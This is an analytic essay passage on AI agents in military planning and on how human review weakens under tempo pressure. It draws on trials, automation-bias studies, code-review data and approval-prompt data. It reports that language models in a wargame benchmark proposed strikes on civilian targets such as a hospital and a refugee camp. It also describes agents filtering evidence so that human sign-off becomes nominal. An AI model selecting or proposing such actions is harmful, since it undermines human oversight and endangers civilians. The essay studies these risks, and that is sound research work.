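*Artificial Intelligence in War* (2020), by the economist Goldfarb and the political scientist Lindsay, makes the best-developed opposing case. It divides a decision into data, prediction, judgment and action. Prediction means filling in missing information, and judgment means deciding what the possible outcomes are worth. Software might estimate an 80% chance that a vehicle is a missile launcher, but it takes judgment to decide whether 80% is enough to justify a strike when the vehicle is parked beside a block of flats.

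Goldfarb and Lindsay expect easier prediction to increase the demand for judgment, much as cheaper bread increases the demand for butter, because someone has to decide what to do about each new estimate. They find support in military history, where guided weapons allowed smaller forces to hit more targets. Using these weapons well required more complex command and control, and headquarters grew. Machines moved human labour to other parts of the process and eliminated less of it than people expected.

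Goldfarb and Lindsay then sort military work by the supply of data and the difficulty of the judgments. They expect full automation of many tasks in logistics and administration, where data is plentiful and goals are clear. Intelligence and planning also have plenty of data but require difficult judgments, so people must work hard to guide and audit the software. Where goals are clear but data is poor, they see a risk that an automated system will strike the wrong target. They leave strategy and command to people because both good data and clear goals are lacking there.

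Goldfarb and Lindsay concede that if people can specify their judgment precisely in advance, a machine can apply it to any number of cases. An Aegis crew does this when it enters firing rules before an attack. But Goldfarb and Lindsay think people can seldom do this in war, because situations vary too much and because an intelligent enemy will change the problem once software becomes good at solving it.

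This is a persuasive argument that armies will need good officers, but it is less informative about how they will use the ones they have. Training a capable planner takes years, while a headquarters can start another agent in an afternoon. If agents raise the demand for judgment faster than an army can supply it, the result is the queue described above, and overloaded officers may approve what they haven't examined. Human judgment could therefore become both more valuable and scarcer where it matters. Goldfarb and Lindsay (2022) come close to saying this in *Prediction and Judgment* when they warn that good data and clear judgment may be in short supply in war.

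Technology has also blurred their distinction since 2020. They were writing about machine learning that recognises patterns and estimates outcomes. A language-model agent can also draft a comparison of three courses of action, which must give some weight to casualties, delay and fuel. Those weights are judgments even if no officer chose them. Scale AI expects agents to become able to weigh trade-offs that intelligence, operations and plans officers now help a commander with. The distinction still holds in principle, but an agent can end up making judgments that nobody decided to delegate.

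Lindsay (2023), in *War Is from Mars, AI Is from Venus*, doubts that war at machine speed is coming, and jokes that it is always ten years away. Commercial AI depends on plentiful data, many chances to train and a stable legal order, all of which are scarce in war. He cites the Strategic Defense Initiative, the Reagan administration's missile-defence programme, whose planners justified automation by the speed of the decisions required. It remained a research project. Lindsay expects armed forces that adopt AI to surround it with more formal procedures and end up with unmanageable administrative complexity.

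The arrival of agents in American headquarters counts against Lindsay's view of their adoption, but hardly against his view of their performance, about which there is little public evidence. The administrative complexity he predicts may support the argument he doubts, because more procedures would give officers more items to approve and less time for each.

### Deadlines that commanders choose

Staffs do much of their work long before anyone needs the result. Scale AI says that a plan for a whole theatre can take up to two years, and that staffs usually prepare such plans ahead of a particular contingency. A commander who starts a crisis with a plan already prepared has made many of the difficult judgments without hurry, so on this view commanders can largely avoid tempo pressure.

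The company replies that an enemy's opening move can make large parts of a standing plan irrelevant, which is surely true of some plans. It looks forward to "living plans" that agents would revise as new data arrived. Jensen and colleagues imagine agents working on a war plan through the night and presenting recommended changes in the morning. This would create a new deadline, because an officer who once had months to examine a single plan would have a list of changes to clear every day. An army could avoid this by revising its plans monthly, unless it had reason to think a month was too long.

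Planning ahead can also lead to delegation. Suppose a staff approves a rule in July that an agent will send convoys by the northern road if a certain bridge falls. The bridge falls in October and the agent issues the orders without anyone judging whether the northern road is safe that day. This is formal delegation, even though people judged the rule carefully in July, and it may be reasonable, depending on how well the staff foresaw the conditions in October.

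Faster decisions can also be worse. Altmann and Sauer recall Cold War false alarms, when sunlight reflected off clouds or a training tape loaded by mistake looked like a nuclear attack. Ballistic missiles would have taken 10 to 30 minutes to arrive, and people used that time to establish that no missiles were coming. Automated systems can also react to each other. In 2011 two booksellers' pricing programs raised the price of an out-of-print biology textbook to $23.7 million on Amazon before one of the sellers noticed. Nobody bought the book, but two opposing headquarters could do serious damage before anyone noticed a similar spiral.

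Goldfarb and Lindsay doubt that AI will speed up war. Faster units need more coordination with one another and with allies, and an enemy that can't match the software will attack the people guiding it, for example with disinformation. Wars could become longer and less decisive. Even Scale AI, which promotes speed throughout its paper, lists among the dangers of a hacked agent "plausible-but-wrong courses of action humans approve under tempo".

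These points suggest that staff work could avoid repeating what happened in point defence, but a repeat may still be likely. A general can set a deadline and later relax it, but the captain in the fires cell who does the reviewing has no more control over that deadline than a ship's crew has over when a missile arrives.

### The case for supervision

Supporters' best argument for the change is that human attention is scarce. An officer who must approve every movement of a surveillance drone has less time to examine a strike, so taking the officer out of small decisions could improve the large ones. Scale AI cites Aegis, Patriot and Phalanx as precedents for moving commanders "on the loop", and it proposes that the degree of delegation depend on the mission. Agents could have wide freedom where effects are urgent, tightly bounded or largely reversible. Individual targeting, fighting in cities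 and actions that could escalate a war would probably need a direct human decision "even at some cost in tempo". Scale AI sells this kind of product and is using the document to seek funding for it, so its recommendation to go slower in some areas deserves some credit.

In the paper's most useful example, a Pentagon office in 2020 tested software that watches camera feeds for intruders at military sites. The software did as well as human guards, or better, in bright daylight and full darkness, but performed poorly at dawn and dusk. The office advised that sites could halve their guards when the software was reliable but should use all of them when it wasn't. This is delegation at its best, because the office had measured the software's limits. But the testers could tell whether there was an intruder in the picture, and a staff rarely has such a clear right answer when it tests a campaign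 plan.

The company uses "on the loop" loosely, which hides a more serious difficulty. In planning, the commander would still decide, but later in the process and among options that software has prepared. In surveillance, when software sends a drone elsewhere, nobody can recover what it would have seen in the meantime, though the company presumably regards automatic sensor tasking as reversible because an operator can send the drone back.

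In 2023, analysts at the Special Competitive Studies Project told Breaking Defense that AI should write plans and people should carry them out. Justin Lynch, who led its defence studies, worried about what he called the Thomas Becket problem. Henry II is said to have complained aloud about Becket, his archbishop, and some of his knights took the complaint as an order and killed Becket. An agent could similarly misinterpret a commander's instruction to "remove" an obstacle. The analysts therefore wanted a knowledgeable person to check every plan before anyone acted on it.

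Their scheme was less strict than that rule suggests. It had a basic tier in which AI summarises and drafts, a middle tier in which it finds the right databases and tools, and an "agentic" tier in which it carries out some tasks under tight controls. Their examples of agentic tasks were gathering missing information and organising supply convoys. Both are execution, and a convoy order can put drivers on a mined road. One of the analysts, Ylber Bajraktari, also defended the rule by saying that the technology for automated execution did not yet exist. That reason was bound to weaken as the technology developed, but Lynch's worry about misread instructions still applies.

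### Davidovic's argument about who really decides

Scale AI and the Special Competitive Studies Project would both keep a person in charge of killing and let agents do more of the work that comes before it. In *The End of Human Judgment in the Kill Chain* (2026), Davidovic, an ethicist at the Peace Research Institute Oslo and the University of Iowa, argues that this division fails. Her main example is data fusion, which combines reports from many sensors and sources into one picture of the battlefield. Suppose a radar measures a vehicle at 45 mph while a camera puts it at 38. An agent may reasonably conclude that the two sensors have seen the same vehicle. If there were actually two, one disappears from the map without any officer deciding to ignore it.

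She identifies four features that make language-model agents attractive for this work. They have initiative, so they can task another sensor without asking and judge for themselves when to consult a person. They can interpret loose instructions and messy evidence. If a commander said that one of several trucks held a hostage, the agent would work out which one from glimpses of clothing on three cameras. They also break a broad goal into smaller ones and reorder these as events change. Finally, their memory affects what they do next, so an agent may treat a faint radar pattern as dangerous because a similar one preceded an ambush.

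According to Davidovic, each of these features moves decisions away from people. A programmer can write a rule about when the agent must ask for help, but if a language model interprets the rule, the model helps determine when the rule applies. The agent also breaks a commander's intention into parts before it reaches the battlefield. Memory makes mistakes harder to recognise, because an observer who sees odd behaviour can't easily tell whether the agent has made a mistake or is acting on information the observer doesn't have.

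She argues that nearly all international proposals on military AI require some form of human judgment, though they disagree about what kind and where. At a minimum, she says, that judgment must be a key part of the explanation of why one target was struck and another was not. In her view, most of that explanation lies in how somebody combined and analysed the data. If agents do that work, human judgment explains too little of the outcome to satisfy the requirement, even if a person gives final approval.

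One of the three objections she considers is that people exercise enough judgment when they design and test the agent. She replies that human intentions no longer explain a result that is too far removed from them, and that this is true of an agent that rewrites its own sub-goals and draws on changing memories. Her reply seems right for a general-purpose agent. It is weaker for a narrow agent whose options engineers have fixed in advance, which would be more like the older defensive systems.

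Another objection is that people could supervise the agents as they work. Davidovic answers that no person could follow so many steps in real time, so AI would have to do the supervising, and the people in charge would judge whether the agents were performing properly, no longer whether the target was right. Her point about volume is convincing, but supervision need not cover every step. An analyst could redo a random sample of the agents' work from the raw reports. Engineers could also build in hard limits that no language model interprets, as Davidovic herself recommends. She leaves open whether it would be enough for people to oversee agents that oversee other agents, so her claim that the risk probably can't be mitigated looks too strong.

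The remaining objection, that a human still makes the final decision to strike, matters most for staff work. In reply, Davidovic describes a police officer who tells a prosecutor that someone resembling the suspect was near the murder scene and that the suspect owns the same type of gun as the killer. The officer leaves out video evidence that the suspect was elsewhere, and the prosecutor charges an innocent person. She filed the charges, but the main reason for the error is that the officer withheld the video. A commander who reasons well about evidence an agent has selected would be in the prosecutor's position.

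The analogy shows that a careful final decision can be worth very little, but not that it always is. Every prosecutor depends on evidence that the police have selected, yet most people don't regard all prosecutions as empty formalities. The officer in the story withheld the one fact that would have settled the matter. In a sound legal system, the prosecutor could ask for the full file, and a defence lawyer would be looking for the alibi. The final decision is worth little when the evidence is badly selected and the person deciding has no practical way to discover this.

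Analysts, not commanders, used to compare the radar track with the camera image, so an agent mostly displaces the analysts' judgment. This doesn't solve the problem with the commander's final sign-off, but giving an analyst access to what the agent discarded, and enough time to review it, could repair the process. Rejected nominations also offer a test of the commander's role, because a commander who regularly rejects them for reasons the agent did not supply is clearly helping to decide what gets struck.

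Davidovic uses Anduril's Lattice as her model of a battle-management system but says there is no public evidence that it has a language-model agent at its core. Her claim is about agents that armed forces are likely to field, and her reasons for expecting them include the Pentagon's January 2026 strategy. She thinks a ban would be unrealistic and instead wants better testing and limits on how far human judgment may be from the outcome. She also wants an end to treating a person's final approval as the main safeguard, because she considers that approval "window-dressing" in these cases.

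If she is even partly right, upstream selection can begin on the day a headquarters installs the agent, even if every review step stays in place and every officer does the job properly. Formal delegation, by contrast, requires an order, and nominal approval usually develops as the workload grows. Tempo pressure would still be the cause of upstream selection if the headquarters bought the agent because its analysts could no longer keep up with the data.

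## Trials of planning agents and experiments on human checking

Military trials of planning software have mostly measured speed, and some have also measured the quality of the plans. Very few have measured how often the people who check a plan catch its mistakes, although this is probably what tempo pressure would change most. The number of mistakes that get past review in an hour is

n × e × (1 − c)

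where n is the number of outputs, e is the share of them that are wrong, and c is the share of wrong outputs that reviewers catch. An agent raises n and may lower e, while a reviewer with less time for each output will probably have a lower c. The trials provide many figures for n and a few for e. Most of the evidence on c comes from experiments in which nobody was planning a military operation.

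### The DASH experiments

In 2025 the US Air Force ran three two-week experiments in Las Vegas called DASH (Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming). In each one, software teams, mostly from industry, built tools for battle managers, who direct aircraft and weapons during a fight. Crews then tried the tools in a simulated battle. The public accounts do not give the number of operators. They also seldom make clear which tools used language models, so the results are evidence about machine-made plans in general and only partly about staff agents.

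In the April experiment, American and Canadian battle managers worked out the best response to each thing they detected, such as attacking, rescuing or resupplying it. They did one scenario unaided, then similar ones with the new tools. According to AFCEA's *Air Force Accelerates Battlefield Decisions With Human-Machine Teaming*, average decision time fell seven-fold and the software generated three times as many valid solutions. Colonel Christopher Cannon, who led the effort, said the machines' errors were "on par with human error". But all the crews had practised before they received the tools, so practice may explain some of the gain. The Air Force could have separated the two effects by giving half the crews the tools first.

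The task in DASH 2 was to match weapons to targets already identified. The Department of War's *Air Force Experiments With AI, Boosts Battle Management Speed, Accuracy* (2025) reports that the tools made recommendations in under ten seconds. Two companies' tools each produced more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour. That is about 300 per problem, or one every 0.6 seconds, too many for any officer to read. *How the US Air Force Is Building AI Into Battle Management* (Collins 2026) notes that the two tools also ranked their recommendations by the situation and the commander's intent. Anyone using such a tool in a real operation would see only the top of the ranking, which would be upstream selection.

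The department described the tools' accuracy as on par with that of people. Major General Robert Claude, who worked on the same programme, was more cautious, saying in Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025) that some of the machine-made plans were not completely viable. The errors were subtle, such as choosing the wrong sensor for the weather. The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations* contrasts his remarks with the enthusiasm of an official press release a few days earlier. Both accounts could be true if the human plans had similar flaws. Claude also pointed out that the developers had had only two weeks, and the department said that one adjustment to a single algorithm would have raised its share of valid recommendations from 70% to more than 90%.

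Even the speed of the tools in DASH 2 is unclear. Claude said that people produced three plans in about 16 minutes and the software produced ten in about eight seconds, from which Breaking Defense calculated that the software was 400 times faster per plan. Collins quotes Colonel John Ohlund, who by then directed the programme, as saying "16-fold". The lower figure may include steps that the higher one leaves out, such as the time a person took to use the result, but neither officer explained the difference publicly. For a headquarters, the time from problem to decision matters more than the time the software takes to produce plans.

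For DASH 3, seven teams built tools that drafted courses of action for problems such as long-range strikes or moving aircraft to new bases. Henley reports in *Human-machine teaming in battle management*, an official Air Force account, that the software took less than a minute, while American, British and Canadian operators typically took about 19 minutes. Ohlund said that 97% of the best tool's plans were viable and tactically valid, compared with 48% of the human plans. His team saw no hallucinations (confident but false statements by a model), which Breaking Defense (2026) called a stark contrast with other recent Air Force tests.

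The gap between 97% and 48% is too large to dismiss, but it probably overstates the software's advantage. Ohlund compared the best of several tools with the typical human result, and the Air Force has not said who judged the plans or what made one viable. The simulation also did not fully include weather, and organisers added its effects by hand, for example by announcing that an airfield had closed. Claude had mentioned weather when describing the errors in DASH 2, so DASH 3 may not have tested a weakness the Air Force already knew about.

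We can combine the DASH 3 figures with the formula above, assuming the 19 minutes were for a single plan. A crew then makes about three plans an hour by hand, and a tool makes 60. The catch rates in the table are invented.

| | By hand | Tool, careful review | Tool, hurried review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plans per hour | 3 | 60 | 60 |
| Flawed plans per hour | 1.6 | 1.8 | 1.8 |
| Share of flaws the reviewer catches | 80% | 80% | 20% |
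| Flawed plans approved per hour | 0.3 | 0.4 | 1.4 |
| Flawed plans as a share of those approved | 18% | 0.6% | 2.4% |

On these numbers, a crew that needs one plan for one mission is much better off with the tool, even if the reviewer is careless, which is a serious argument for automation. But a headquarters that acts on everything it approves, as it might with target nominations or sensor taskings, would act on more than four times as many mistakes per hour if the tool's speed led it to hurry its reviews. The total harm could rise even though each output would be more reliable.

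The operators also came to trust the tools. Lieutenant Ashley Nguyen, an initially sceptical participant, told Henley that some outputs were "about 80% solutions" and that this increased her trust. An 80% solution is a good start for someone with time to fix the rest. Henley presents the growing trust as a success, but gives no figures on whether operators kept finding the flaws as their trust grew.

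In May 2026 the Air Force ran a follow-up called MASH, which combined software from all three experiments, according to EIN Presswire's *Space Force Integrates with Air Force in AI Sprint*. If three such tools worked in sequence, each right 90% of the time and with independent errors, the chain would be right only about 73% of the time. Host (2026) quotes Ohlund as saying that early trends showed a "significant acceleration" while the analysis continued (*USAF Sees Faster Decision-Making Speed in MASH ABMS Experiment*). ExecutiveGov's *DAF Advances AI, C2 Modernization in Latest DASH Experiment* mentions that researchers collected data on operators' workload in the most recent DASH, but published error rates would be more useful.

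### Planning staffs with and without agents

DASH simulated decisions in the middle of a battle, while Thunderforge is for slower planning. The best-known claim about Thunderforge comes from Scale AI: teams reportedly completed mission analysis 36% faster, with output as good as that of control groups or better. Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026) repeats the claim in its summary of a Breaking Defense item promoting a Scale AI eBook. The tester is an unnamed "leading defense research organization".

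Control groups would make this a stronger design than a before-and-after comparison. But no test report appears to be public, so the figure should be treated as the vendor's claim. It is unclear how many teams took part, who scored their work, and whether the testers checked what the teams missed. The figure also covers less than the company's advertising suggests, because it applies only to mission analysis, the step in planning at which a staff works out what its orders require. If that step takes 30% of planning time, doing it 36% faster shortens the whole process by about 11%.

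Small Wars Journal's *Enhancing Mission Analysis* (2026) describes an experiment at the US Army's Command and General Staff College. Fourteen students did a mission analysis by the usual methods, with minimal AI support. Two others built a set of agents on a Palantir platform and used them for the same scenario. The larger group took about five hours (roughly 70 person-hours), while the pair took two hours (four person-hours), including an hour to set up the agents.

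The experimenters rated the pair's briefing as 60% equivalent to the larger group's, or 90% without the slides that relied on maps and diagrams, which the agents could not draw. They preferred the agents' problem and mission statements to the students'. In *Understanding LLM Limitations in Tactical Mission Planning* (2025), Schroder, Raskin and colleagues found similar weaknesses when they adapted Palantir software to draft courses of action for a battalion. The software produced workable plans for some scenarios, but its outputs were inconsistent, it misinterpreted some data, and it handled graphics poorly.

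The staff college experiment compared one group with one pair, and the article doesn't identify who scored the work. "Equivalence" is also a strange measure of quality, because an agent would lose marks for correcting a human mistake. Still, the human briefing was a useful comparison. The agents' briefing lacked some elements, including risk assessments, and the experimenters traced the omissions to gaps in their own instructions. In an operation there would be no second briefing by 14 people, so an officer would have to notice any omissions without one.

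The design of the agents made this harder. One agent analysed the orders, another studied the enemy, and a third combined their work. A fourth wrote the briefing from their output and had no access to the original documents, so it could not restore a fact that an earlier agent had dropped. A commander who relied only on the briefing could not restore it either.

The best account from a working unit comes from three brigade staff officers in the 101st Airborne Division. Writing for the Modern War Institute, a research centre at West Point, they describe an exercise at Fort Polk, Louisiana, in which the staff used AI tools to produce three complete brigade orders in about 23 hours each. In one case, the lead planner stood at a map and talked through a defensive operation for 20 minutes, and a tool turned the transcript into a draft order half an hour later. The staff also sent its battalions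 a warning order, an early notice of the coming mission, within an hour of receiving its own instructions.

There was no comparison group, though the officers believe most brigade staffs are considerably slower in such exercises. They used the tools to extract tasks, format, draft, and generate awkward questions about the plan. The planner, the commander and the operations officer developed the courses of action by hand. The tools' role was much narrower than the one Thunderforge's backers have in mind, and it left the main choices to people.

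The tools made mistakes that could have killed soldiers. They named the wrong units, reversed phase lines (the lines on a map that coordinate an advance), and invented plausible names for control measures that did not exist. Some estimates of travel time were off by 30 to 60 minutes. The officers say section chiefs caught these errors because they refused to treat the AI's output as validated. This shows that a disciplined staff can review such drafts properly, but the officers could list only the errors that somebody had found, so the share that got through is unknown. They also did not count the errors or the time their colleagues spent looking for them.

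They also say that the time saved went into thinking about the fight, as Goldfarb and Lindsay would expect. But the brigade was following an Army rule that a headquarters should use only a third of the available time and leave the rest to its subordinates. The software's speed was not the reason the order was due in six hours. A headquarters under attack might have to use the saved time to issue its order sooner instead.

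### How people treat a machine's advice

During a wargame about the Pacific at the US Army War College in July 2025, a team asked early on for a plan from Donovan, a Scale AI system running GPT-4o. The plan looked sound but ignored limits on resources. *AI Command and Staff* (Wilcox and Metcalf, 2026) reports that the players took 30 minutes to notice. Even then, one of them deferred to the system, saying, "The machine said it was okay." Wilcox and Metcalf think the team nearly lost the game because of the delay.

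This is an example of anchoring, in which a first suggestion limits what people go on to consider. It suggests that reviewers can come to approve plans in name only, even when they have half an hour. The instructors had initially discouraged the team from using AI because of problems in earlier experiments, so they had presumably seen similar behaviour before. But this was one team in one game, and Wilcox and Metcalf call their evidence anecdotal. Human staff officers also become attached to bad plans.

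Wilcox and Metcalf also describe an exercise in which Army strategists in training drafted American policy after a Chinese cyberattack. None of the students' papers mentioned Taiwan, and neither did Donovan. They conclude that such systems can't reason about situations without precedent, but one exercise with one older model is weak evidence for such a broad claim. The more useful finding is that people and software overlooked the same thing, so checking one against the other did not help. The lead facilitator noticed the omission after comparing the students' work with that of earlier classes.

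Controlled experiments can show how common such behaviour is. Mary Cummings, an engineer and former US Navy pilot, warned in *Automation Bias in Intelligent Time Critical Decision Support Systems* (2004) that people may stop looking for contrary evidence once a computer has given them an answer. Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn tested this in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024) by asking about 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify aircraft with advice from a person or an AI. Participants who knew least about AI were slightly inclined to distrust it. Those who knew a little relied on it too much, and this over-reliance levelled off among those who knew most. If the same is true of officers, a short introduction to a new agent could make them worse at checking its work for a while.

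There is some evidence that military education reduces automation bias. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compared 236 West Point cadets with 702 members of the public who were similar in age and background, and found the cadets less prone to it. According to Defense One (2026), the researchers had considered before seeing the results that the pressures of battle might instead make military personnel more willing to trust a faulty system.

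The result counts against the idea that officers will simply follow the system's recommendations. But the cadets were students in a study and were not under fire. The researchers want similar experiments with sergeants and with mid- and late-career officers, who do much of the work in a headquarters. They also found that reducing over-reliance on AI does not automatically reduce excessive distrust of it. They caution that some of the risk comes from decisions by senior military organisations, which individual operators cannot correct. This caution is the most relevant to tempo pressure, because a well-trained captain who has 30 seconds for each nomination may have no automation bias and still be unable to check it.

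The design of the screen may matter too. *Black Box Warfare* (2026) studied how people responded to advice from a close replica of a military targeting system. An abstract in Schneier on Security's *AI for Military Support* (2026), probably from the same study, reports that showing people the reasons for a recommendation made them less averse to the algorithm and more thoughtful in evaluating it. More thoughtful evaluation would help, but lower aversion helps only when the recommendation is right, and a language model can write a convincing explanation for a bad plan. Reading explanations also takes time, so the benefit might disappear in a busy headquarters.

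The most direct test of time pressure was a medical experiment, *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026). Experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in tissue samples and then received an AI's estimate, which was sometimes wrong. The important threshold was 25%. In 560 assessments with AI support, the experts switched to the AI's side of that threshold 67 times. They corrected their own mistake in 29 of those cases and abandoned a correct judgment in the other 38. The researchers count those 38 as automation bias, a rate of about 7%.

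The rate at which experts gave in to bad advice stayed at about 7% under time pressure. The argument that human approval becomes nominal most needs support on this point, and the study did not provide it. When experts did give in under time pressure, however, their estimates were further from the truth. The researchers had to discard some data and could offer only descriptive statistics for this part of the study, so they could easily have missed a modest effect.

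The 7% figure may also make the experts look more resistant than they were, because its denominator includes assessments in which the AI was right. If there had been 100 cases in which an expert started out right and the AI was wrong, 38 reversals would mean that the experts caught only 62% of the misleading advice. The 100 cases are hypothetical, but a commander would need to know what share of misleading advice experts catch.

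Unlike most staff officers, the experts had also formed their own view before they saw the AI's, and they could look at the whole sample. In the War College game, the team asked for the machine's plan first. An officer checking an agent's summary usually has no independent estimate and may not have the underlying reports. A headquarters could copy the medical experts' procedure by having an officer sketch an answer before opening the agent's draft. This would probably help, but it would use up some of the time the agent had saved.

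### What a skipped review might let through

The harm from skipping a review depends on what the models get wrong. In *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War*, Drinkall (2025) tested whether models would choose unlawful or especially harmful targets. In each simulation, one model played all six countries in an air war lasting 14 turns. Each country chose up to three actions per turn from a list of 30, ranging from diplomatic messages to air strikes. The list included five strikes on military targets, five on dual-use targets such as ports and power stations, and five on civilian targets, including a hospital and a refugee camp.

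Drinkall ran 30 simulations with each of three models, split equally among settings in the South China Sea, Eastern Europe and the Middle East. Every model attacked civilian targets in some runs, breaching the legal principle of distinction, which allows attacks only on military objectives.

| Model | Runs with at least one civilian strike | Civilian strikes per run (95% confidence interval) | Dual-use strikes per run |
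|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3.1 | 66.7% | 3.47 (2.03 to 4.91) | 17.43 |
| GPT-4o | about 33% | 1.50 (0.41 to 2.59) | 16.83 |
| Gemini-2.5 | 16.7% | 0.90 (0.11 to 1.69) | 14.77 |

The intervals are wide, and the only statistically significant difference in the number of civilian strikes was between LLaMA-3.1 and Gemini-2.5. The models did not differ significantly in dual-use strikes, which can be lawful but call for a careful judgment about civilian harm. The region did not significantly affect the number of civilian strikes. An army's choice of model may therefore affect how often its agent proposes something illegal.

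The strikes also became more harmful as the runs went on. Drinkall scored each civilian or dual-use strike by expected civilian deaths, based on past attacks of the same type. The scores ranged from 5 for a bridge to 221 for a residential area. The average score per strike rose from 16.5 in the first four turns to 27.7 in the last five. These scores can be used to compare models but not to predict casualties. The trend could be a concern for agents that work on a conflict continuously for weeks, but the models in this simulation were also responding to a war that other copies of themselves were escalating.

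Six countries taking up to three actions each per turn could take up to 252 actions in a 14-turn run. If they took that many, civilian strikes made up about 1.4% of LLaMA-3.1's actions on average and about 0.4% of Gemini-2.5's. A reviewer who sampled a few dozen actions could easily see no violation and conclude that the model was safe.

On the other hand, these errors were very easy to recognise, because the menu labelled the targets. Any officer who read the words "refugee camp" would presumably reject the strike. So the benchmark mostly measures errors that even a brief human review would prevent and formal delegation would let through. It provides little evidence about the harder case, in which the agent lists a shelter as a command post. To find that error, a reviewer would have to go back to the evidence, which is the first step a hurried reviewer would skip.

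Half of the available actions were strikes, and Drinkall acknowledges that this may have encouraged the models to attack. There was no human comparison group, so it is impossible to tell whether officers would have done better in the same game. The models played governments rather than staff officers, and nobody had adapted them for military use.

All three models are also old by the standards of late 2026, so their breach rates should not be applied to the agents that armed forces are now fielding. Newer models might well propose fewer unlawful strikes. DASH 3 can't confirm this, because a tactically viable plan can still be illegal, and the Air Force reported no test of legality. Since the models differed so much, a command would have to repeat the benchmark with the one it uses. Drinkall built the benchmark to be reproducible, so this should not be difficult.

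### The missing measurement

None of these trials of planning tools reported both the time saved and the share of known errors that people caught. DASH came closest in its reporting of speed and quality, and the Air Force may already have some of the missing data, because its researchers recorded operators' performance and workload during DASH 2. The Fort Polk officers described successful checks but did not count them. The tumour study counted how often people gave in to wrong advice, with and without time pressure, but its participants judged only one number at a time.

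A better trial would be fairly cheap. Several staffs could work on the same problem, some with an agent and some without, under both generous and tight deadlines. The testers would plant errors in all the drafts given to reviewers. Some errors should be visible on the page, such as an incorrect unit name, and others should be detectable only by checking the sources, such as a fuel shortage that the draft leaves out. The testers would then record how many of each kind the reviewers caught and how long they took. They could later use the same method to monitor a headquarters that uses agents every day.

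The result could go either way. The cadets and the Fort Polk staff suggest that trained people can remain sceptical, while the War College game suggests that a plausible first draft can mislead even a team with time to think. Under a tight deadline, reviewers would probably still catch visible errors more reliably than hidden ones, since section chiefs at Fort Polk found wrong names and reversed lines in finished text. If reviewers under pressure still caught most of the hidden errors, there would be much less reason to expect approval to become nominal. For now, a commander who wants to shorten a review can cite a seven-fold or 36% gain in speed, but there is no comparable figure for what the review prevents.

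## Records from civilian work: what happens to review when agents speed up

Software companies already keep much of the data that the military trials lack. Programmers submit their work as pull requests, proposed changes that colleagues review before the company merges them. The system records who approved each one and when. Programmers are also the heaviest users of agents. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that software engineering accounted for nearly half of the actions agents took through the public interface to the company's Claude models.

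### A company that doubled its output

In June 2025 the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company set its engineers the target of using AI to double the number of pull requests each of them merged per month within a year. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 of the company's developers from January 2024 to April 2026. By the end, the number of pull requests submitted per active developer was 2.09 times what it had been in early 2025, and the company labelled about 90% of them as AI-authored. AI probably did not cause all of the increase. After allowing for changes that affected everyone in the same month, the researchers estimated that AI had multiplied submissions by roughly 1.5.

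Reviewers had to deal with the whole increase, whatever its cause. The company's total number of pull requests grew 3.1-fold while the number of reviewers grew 1.5-fold, so the average load per reviewer roughly doubled. The share of pull requests that a person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, while the share that an AI tool reviewed rose from about 19% to 84%.

The table combines these percentages with the growth in volume to give approximate figures for every 100 pull requests the company handled before the mandate.

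| | Before the mandate | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| All pull requests | 100 | 310 |
| A person reviewed it and wrote a comment | 39 | 65 |
| A person approved it without comment | 50 | 146 |
| No person reviewed it | 11 | 99 |

People were reviewing more changes than ever, but the number of changes that nobody reviewed grew ninefold. Reviews with comments grew only about as fast as the pool of reviewers, and the median reviewer wrote about three a month throughout. Each person seems to have had a fairly fixed capacity for careful review, and most of the additional changes were either approved without comment or not reviewed by anyone.

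This company used three of the four ways to reduce a review queue: it added reviewers, apparently shortened some reviews, and let software approve some changes on its own. The fourth is to accept fewer proposals, which the company could hardly do because its target was to have more of them.

Delays followed the same pattern. Before the surge, 90% of the merged changes that received a commented human review were finished within about 63 hours. That time rose to a peak of about 114 hours and was still around 73 in 2026. The equivalent time for all merged changes also rose but then recovered, because fewer of them went through this slower review. He et al. conclude that the company kept pace by sending work around careful human review rather than by reviewing faster.

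AI-authored changes took about 20% longer to go from first human review to merging than other changes of similar size by the same author in the same month. They drew about 9% more comments and were no less likely to get a human review. The extra time might have been spent waiting rather than reading, but human review declined for all kinds of code, so over-trust in AI's work is probably not the main explanation, and the volume of code explains the decline better.

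The company's quality measures barely moved. The proportion of changes that undid earlier ones fell slightly. The merge rate fell from 91% to 85%, though the researchers treat it as essentially flat. Code authors were also no more likely to follow an AI-authored change with a bug fix than with a new feature. These results are evidence against the worst fears about skipped reviews. Automated reviewers may have caught what people used to catch, or human review may never have caught much. But the researchers acknowledge that these measures miss outages, hidden defects and code that will be hard to maintain. The company was also an unusually favourable place to try AI.

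It is hard to say how many of the silent approvals were nominal, because the study has no measure of how long reviewers spent reading. A reviewer may read a good change closely and have nothing to add, and half of all changes received a silent approval even before the mandate. The changes that software approved alone are a clearer case. The company had formally delegated those approvals because of a workload that management itself had created.

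### Approving every step

Pull requests come at the end of a piece of work, but coding agents also ask for approval along the way, before they run a command or change a file. The best data on these approvals come from Anthropic, which sells the agent it is measuring, Claude Code, and mostly used its own models to classify what users did.

In the February data, users with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run without any approvals in roughly 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the figure was over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, on about 9% of turns (a turn is the work that follows one instruction), compared with 5% for users with about ten sessions.

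Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users who kept the approval prompts accepted 97% of requests. Most of the commands were probably harmless, so the company had an outside firm test 1,053 paid participants by replacing one request partway through each session with a clearly dangerous command. Of these participants, 143 (13.6%) refused it.

This is close to a planted-error trial, and nobody has published one for military staffs. The testers caught about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. Fatigue evidently made things worse, but most of the problem was there from the start, when testers already missed about five in six. Testers in an artificial environment, with nothing to lose, may well be more careless than an engineer on a live system or an officer in a fires cell. They were also judging single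 commands, which can be harder to understand than a finished plan.

An automated check blocked 89% of the same commands. From 14 August 2026, Anthropic made that check, rather than a person's approval, the default for new sessions on its individual and team plans. Large business customers initially had to opt in. Anthropic has a commercial interest in the change, since it reports that teams using the check ship about 25% more pull requests. It still advises people to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

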